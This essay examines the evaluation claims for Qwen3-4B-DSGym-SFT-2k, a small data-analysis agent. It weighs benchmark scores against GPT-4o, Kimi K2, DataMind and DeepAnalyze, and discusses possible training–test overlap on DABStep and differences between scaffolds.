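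The simulator correctly predicted whether code would run 95.0 percent of the time, but it picked the best of several solutions to a machine-learning problem only 51.8 percent of the time. That is about the same as guessing if each choice was between two. Agents trained with the simulator may therefore learn to write code that works without learning which models predict well, a weakness that agents already showed in DSGym's Kaggle tests.

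## How good the 4-billion-parameter model is

Nie and colleagues have made different claims about the trained model, Qwen3-4B-DSGym-SFT-2k. In the January 2026 abstract, they said it outperforms GPT-4o, but in the same paper's introduction they called it competitive with GPT-4o and the state of the art among *small* models. In their announcement four days later, they left out "small" and claimed "state-of-the-art performance among open-source models", a category that includes models more than 100 times as large. In the later ICML abstract, they claimed only a substantial improvement from training.

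The published scores clearly support the claim of improvement. This table lists them as percentages, along with the scores of three other models. The last row is the unweighted average of the first four rows.

| Question set | Before training | After training | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 | DataMind-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | 45.27 | 59.36 | 60.24 | 63.68 | 49.00 |
| DABStep-easy | 58.33 | 77.78 | 73.61 | 77.78 | 68.06 |
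| DABStep-hard | 2.9 | 33.07 | 7.41 | 28.84 | 2.38 |
| DAEval | 64.47 | 86.19 | 92.26 | 92.82 | 85.79 |
| DSBio | 6.67 | 21.11 | 33.33 | 43.33 | 15.56 |
| Mean without DSBio | 42.7 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Each of the five gains is at least two and a half times its standard error, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain any of them. The largest gain is on the hard DABStep questions, where the model went from 11 correct answers out of 378 to 125.

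### The comparison with GPT-4o

The 4B model beat GPT-4o on both DABStep sets and lost to it on the other three. Most of these differences are small. The two models are less than a point apart on QRData, and the 4B model leads by three questions out of 72 on the easy DABStep set. GPT-4o answered 11 more questions correctly on each of DAEval and DSBio. Each gap is almost twice its standard error, so GPT-4o is probably better on both sets, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

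The hard DABStep questions are the exception. The 4B model answered 97 more of them correctly than GPT-4o did, far more than chance would explain. Its lead in the average comes entirely from this set. On the other general sets, GPT-4o averages 75.4 percent and the 4B model 74.4. Counting every question equally would widen the 4B model's lead, to about 55 percent against 45, but only because the hard DABStep questions make up 378 of the 882 general questions.

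The same average also puts the 4B model ahead of GPT-5, which has a mean of 63.6 at the medium setting, even though GPT-5 scored higher on QRData, DAEval and DSBio. The 4B model's lead comes from one set of questions about payment fees, so the average is a poor basis for a general ranking.

GPT-4o was also fairly easy to beat by January 2026, since Nie and colleagues used the version from August 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Anthropic model in their comparison, beat the 4B model on all five sets and scored twice as high on DSBio.

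### The claim about open-source models

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, and its scores contradict the announcement's broad claim. It tied with the 4B model on the easy DABStep questions, beat it on QRData, DAEval and DSBio, and lost only on the hard DABStep questions. Its average on the general sets is 1.7 points higher, and it answered 39 DSBio questions correctly, compared with 19 for the 4B model.

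The 4B model scored higher on the hard DABStep questions than any other open-weight model in the DSGym paper. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B on all four general sets, though some of the leads are tiny, such as one question over DeepSeek on DABStep-easy and two over Qwen3 235B on DAEval. That is still impressive for a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. All three larger models did better on DSBio.

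### Two other small agents

Nie and colleagues compared their model with two small models that other groups had trained for data analysis. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues trained one of them, DataMind-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025). They collected 3,960 spreadsheets from Kaggle, along with 1,954 databases, and had DeepSeek-V3 write questions about them in 18 categories. They made harder questions by chaining several together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next.

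DeepSeek-V3.1 then tried each question three times, following a general procedure the researchers wrote for that category. A judge model kept a question only if the three answers agreed, and chose the best attempt as the training example. If the answers disagreed, DeepSeek tried again using the judge's criticism. This left 11,707 trajectories, almost six times as many as in DSGym's training set.

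After an initial round of imitation, Qiao and colleagues trained the model by imitation and reinforcement learning together. Training reduced a weighted sum of two losses,

γ*L*(imitation) + (1 − γ)*L*(reinforcement)

where γ starts high and falls, so the model first copies good solutions and later relies more on its own attempts. When all its attempts at a question succeed or all fail, the model learns from the imitation loss alone.

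The 4B model scores higher than DataMind-7B on every set, but by less than half a point on DAEval and by five questions on DSBio. Only the leads on QRData and the hard DABStep questions are clearly larger than chance would produce. Those leads don't show that DSGym's training method is better, because the two models started from different base models. In an appendix, Nie and colleagues mention training DataMind's base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the same 2,000 examples they used for the 4B model. Scores for that model would allow a much fairer comparison, but their accuracy tables don't include it.

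The other small agent has the same base model as DSGym's, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. *Jupyter Agents* (2025) describes how a Hugging Face team fine-tuned that model on about 51,000 synthetic notebooks. The team started with two terabytes of public Kaggle notebooks, about 90 percent of which were duplicates. A language model rated the rest for educational value and wrote questions answerable from the highly rated ones. Qwen3-Coder 480B then solved the questions in new notebooks.

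Hugging Face checked these solutions less strictly than Nie and colleagues checked theirs. It kept solutions whose final answer differed from the reference, because a different but valid way of cleaning the data can change the result. When a dataset was no longer available, a language model made up plausible Python output, so some of the training examples contain results that did not come from running code.

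Nie and colleagues copied this model's DABStep scores, 70.8 percent on easy questions and 3.4 percent on hard ones, from the released model's Hugging Face page, *Jupyter Agent Qwen3-4B Instruct*, rather than running the model themselves. The easy score may be too low. That page lists five passes through the training data, but the Hugging Face team measured 75 percent after five passes and 70.83 percent after seven. The page also lists a gain of 36.3 points over the base model, which fits 75 percent but not 70.8. If 75 percent is right, the DSGym model answered two more of the 72 easy questions correctly.

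The copied scores also come from a different scaffold. Hugging Face measured 38.67 percent on the easy questions for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 52.78 percent after replacing the original scaffold with a simpler one of about 200 lines. In DSGym's scaffold, the same model scored 58.33 percent. This 20-point difference between scaffolds is as large as the gain from training, so a small lead across two scaffolds doesn't show that one model is better. The lead on the hard questions, 125 correct answers against about 13, is too large for the scaffold to explain.

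### A small agent missing from the comparison

The 4B model beats both small agents on the reported scores, but Nie and colleagues left out a stronger one, DeepAnalyze-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) reports that DeepAnalyze-8B answered 70.8 percent of DABStep's easy questions and 32.8 percent of the hard ones correctly. It got 124 hard questions right, one fewer than the DSGym model did.

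This near-tie is hard to interpret because the two agents were tested under different conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.75 percent on the hard questions in DSGym but only 19.8 percent in the study that tested DeepAnalyze, and Hugging Face also measured it below 20 percent. If DSGym's setup makes the hard questions easier for most models, DeepAnalyze might beat the 4-billion-parameter model there. But GPT-4o's scores in the two studies differ by little more than a point, so the effect isn't the same for every model. Finding out which small agent is better would require running both in the same scaffold.

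DeepAnalyze is also meant to do more than give short answers. According to the *DeepAnalyze* abstract, its developers used a curriculum to train it to carry out a whole project, from raw data to a written research report.

### Overlap between training and test

The 4B model's score on the hard DABStep questions needs an explanation. Among the models in the DSGym paper, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on these questions, yet several larger models beat the 4B model on DAEval, where the questions are much easier.

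The most likely explanation is that the model had trained on the same payment files, since some of its training examples came from DABStep seeds. The recorded solutions show how to apply the fee table and the manual, so the model could have learned Adyen's conventions from them. In Ye's experiments, models did much better on the hard questions once they could look up each rule separately, which suggests that learning the conventions could help a lot.

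The training and test sets may overlap in their questions as well as their files. Nie and colleagues probably tested the model on the seed questions, since the published scores cover all 450 DABStep questions. The agents that wrote new questions didn't see the seeds' answers, so this isn't a direct leak. But so many DABStep questions share a form that a synthetic question could easily differ from a test question only in the merchant or the month. The similarity filter would apparently catch this only if the test question was the synthetic question's own seed.

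Results for other small agents fit this explanation. The table lists their DABStep scores in percent. The scores come from different studies, so only large differences matter.

| Model | Training questions about | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-DSGym-SFT-2k | QRData and DABStep files | 77.8 | 33.1 |
| Jupyter Agent 4B | Kaggle datasets | 70.8 | 3.4 |
| DataMind-7B | Kaggle spreadsheets and databases | 68.1 | 2.4 |
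| DataMind-14B | Kaggle spreadsheets and databases | 68.1 | 3.2 |
| SciDisco-14B | scientific datasets | 62.5 | 9.3 |

General training can bring a small model close to the DSGym model on the easy questions, but no model trained on other files reached 10 percent on the hard ones, with the possible exception of DeepAnalyze-8B. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments* contrasts SciDisco with methods "specialised for this benchmark regime", which suggests that DeepAnalyze's training was closer to DABStep, but not that it included DABStep's files.

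Two experiments could measure the effect of the overlap. Nie and colleagues could train the same base model on examples from QRData seeds alone and test it on DABStep. They could also change the fee rules, for instance so that an empty field matches nothing, and give the trained model a manual that explains the new rules. If the model kept applying the old rules, that would suggest it had memorised Adyen's conventions rather than learned to read documentation.

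The overlap makes the result more interesting to some users, because a company usually asks many questions about the same databases and may want a model that knows their conventions. The DSGym result is evidence that training on 2,000 automatically generated examples can turn a small, cheap model into a useful specialist on a fixed set of files, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would do well on another company's files.

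### Gains on DAEval and DSBio

DAEval and DSBio supplied no seeds, so gains on them are better evidence of general improvement. The model's score rose by 21.7 points on DAEval, more than on QRData, which did supply seeds. Familiarity with the files therefore can't be the main reason for improvement on every benchmark. It probably matters most on DABStep, where results depend heavily on a few unusual conventions.

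Part of the DAEval gain may come from practice with DSGym's scaffold and with strict answer formats. A model that computes the right median but reports it in the wrong form gets no credit, and fine-tuning can correct such habits quickly. DataMind-7B reached almost the same DAEval score after training on entirely different data. Several training methods therefore seem able to reach about 86 percent, and DSGym's differs mainly in needing so few examples.

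On DSBio, the model went from 6 correct answers to 19 without any biology in its training examples. Nie and colleagues suggest that planning habits learned from general analysis carried over to scientific work. This is plausible, but the model probably didn't learn much biology. It still answered fewer DSBio questions correctly than any of the large models. To improve models' understanding of a field, Nie and colleagues suggest further training on scientific texts and checked analyses.

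The published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better analysis and how much from completing more tasks. In DARE-bench, much of a small model's improvement came from hitting fewer execution limits and making fewer coding errors. Counting the DSBio attempts that ended without a usable answer before and after training would show whether the same happened here.

### Reliance on shortcuts

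Nie and colleagues also argue that training made the model rely less on shortcuts, because its accuracy fell much less than that of other small open-weight models when they removed the questions from QRData that could be solved with shortcuts.

A smaller drop doesn't require any change in the use of shortcuts. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that the filter removes 25 of them. Before training, a model answers 20 of those 25 correctly and 30 of the other 75. Its accuracy is 50 percent before filtering and 40 percent after, a relative drop of 20 percent. Now suppose that training leaves the first 20 answers exactly as they were but raises the 30 to 44:

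| | Accuracy on all 100 | Accuracy on the remaining 75 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| After training | 64% | 58.7% | 8% |

The drop has shrunk by more than half, although the model handles the shortcut-solvable questions as it did before. Better analysis of the remaining questions is enough to produce this change. To test for reliance on shortcuts, researchers could give the model the questions without the files, both before and after training, and compare how many it answers correctly.

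### Missing tests

Nie and colleagues call the model a data science agent, but report only its scores on analysis questions. The untrained version was weak on Kaggle competitions and produced valid files for only half of MLEBench-Lite. Training might have improved its competition results, because the model now works in smaller steps. It might also have made them worse, because the training covered only one kind of work, and narrow training had that effect in DARE-bench.

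The scores also come from a single trained model, tested once at temperature 0. Repeating the test would show how much the model's answers vary, and retraining with the examples in a different random order would show how much the scores depend on luck in training. Hugging Face's results give a rough idea of how sensitive such training can be. Its model scored 73.61, 75 and 70.83 percent on the easy DABStep questions after three, five and seven passes through the data. The highest and lowest scores differ by three questions, the same as the DSGym model's lead over GPT-4o on that set. That difference is far too small to cast doubt on the DSGym model's gain on the hard questions.

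Independent tests would be especially useful because earlier claims of this kind have depended on the choice of benchmarks. Qiao and colleagues reported that DataMind-14B, the larger version of their model, averaged 71.16 percent on three tests, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.44. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, the same model scored 3.2 percent on the hard DABStep questions, while GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 15.3. On DataSciBench, a test of complete data science workflows, DataMind-14B succeeded 20.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.9 percent for GPT-5 Mini. That study didn't test the DSGym model.

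Nie and colleagues say in both the paper and the announcement that they released the model. Other groups could use its weights to test it on Kaggle competitions or altered DABStep files without repeating the training.

### Small open data agents in 2026

Developers have continued to improve small data agents since January 2026, but they rarely test them on DSGym's filtered questions, so few of their scores are directly comparable with the DSGym model's. The agent that Qiu and colleagues trained with step rewards scored 78.73 percent on DABench, the unfiltered source of DAEval. DataMind-7B allows a rough comparison because it scored 77.30 percent on DABench in its developers' test and 85.79 percent on DAEval. The agent trained with step rewards would thus probably score close to the DSGym model's 86.19 percent on DAEval.

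*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments* introduces SciDisco-14B, a model trained on tasks with a hidden map of the necessary analytical steps. A program checked the model's code and output at every turn and rewarded it only for completing a new step on the map. SciDisco-14B scored 35.2 percent on DiscoveryBench, compared with 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini and 34.7 for Intern-S1-Pro, an open model with about a trillion parameters. But it scored poorly on the hard DABStep questions, so strength on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

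Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) changed the system around the model as well as the model itself. In *EvoDS*, a manager agent hands work to five specialists, such as one for cleaning data and one for debugging. When a specialist lacks a tool, it writes one, tests it and stores it. A tool joins the specialist's permanent set once the specialist has needed to create it three times. Each specialist returns a short summary instead of its full output, which keeps the manager's history from growing too long. After imitation and reinforcement learning, EvoDS beat earlier open data science agents by an average of 28.9 percent on four benchmarks.

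Newer base models have also raised the starting point. AdithyaSK, in *Data Agent*, reports results for an open agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size as DSGym's base model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on 366 held-out analysis tasks from 60.0 to 66.0 percent with one attempt per task, and the share solved at least once in four attempts from 74.0 to 80.2 percent. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the developer picked the version that did best on those same tasks.
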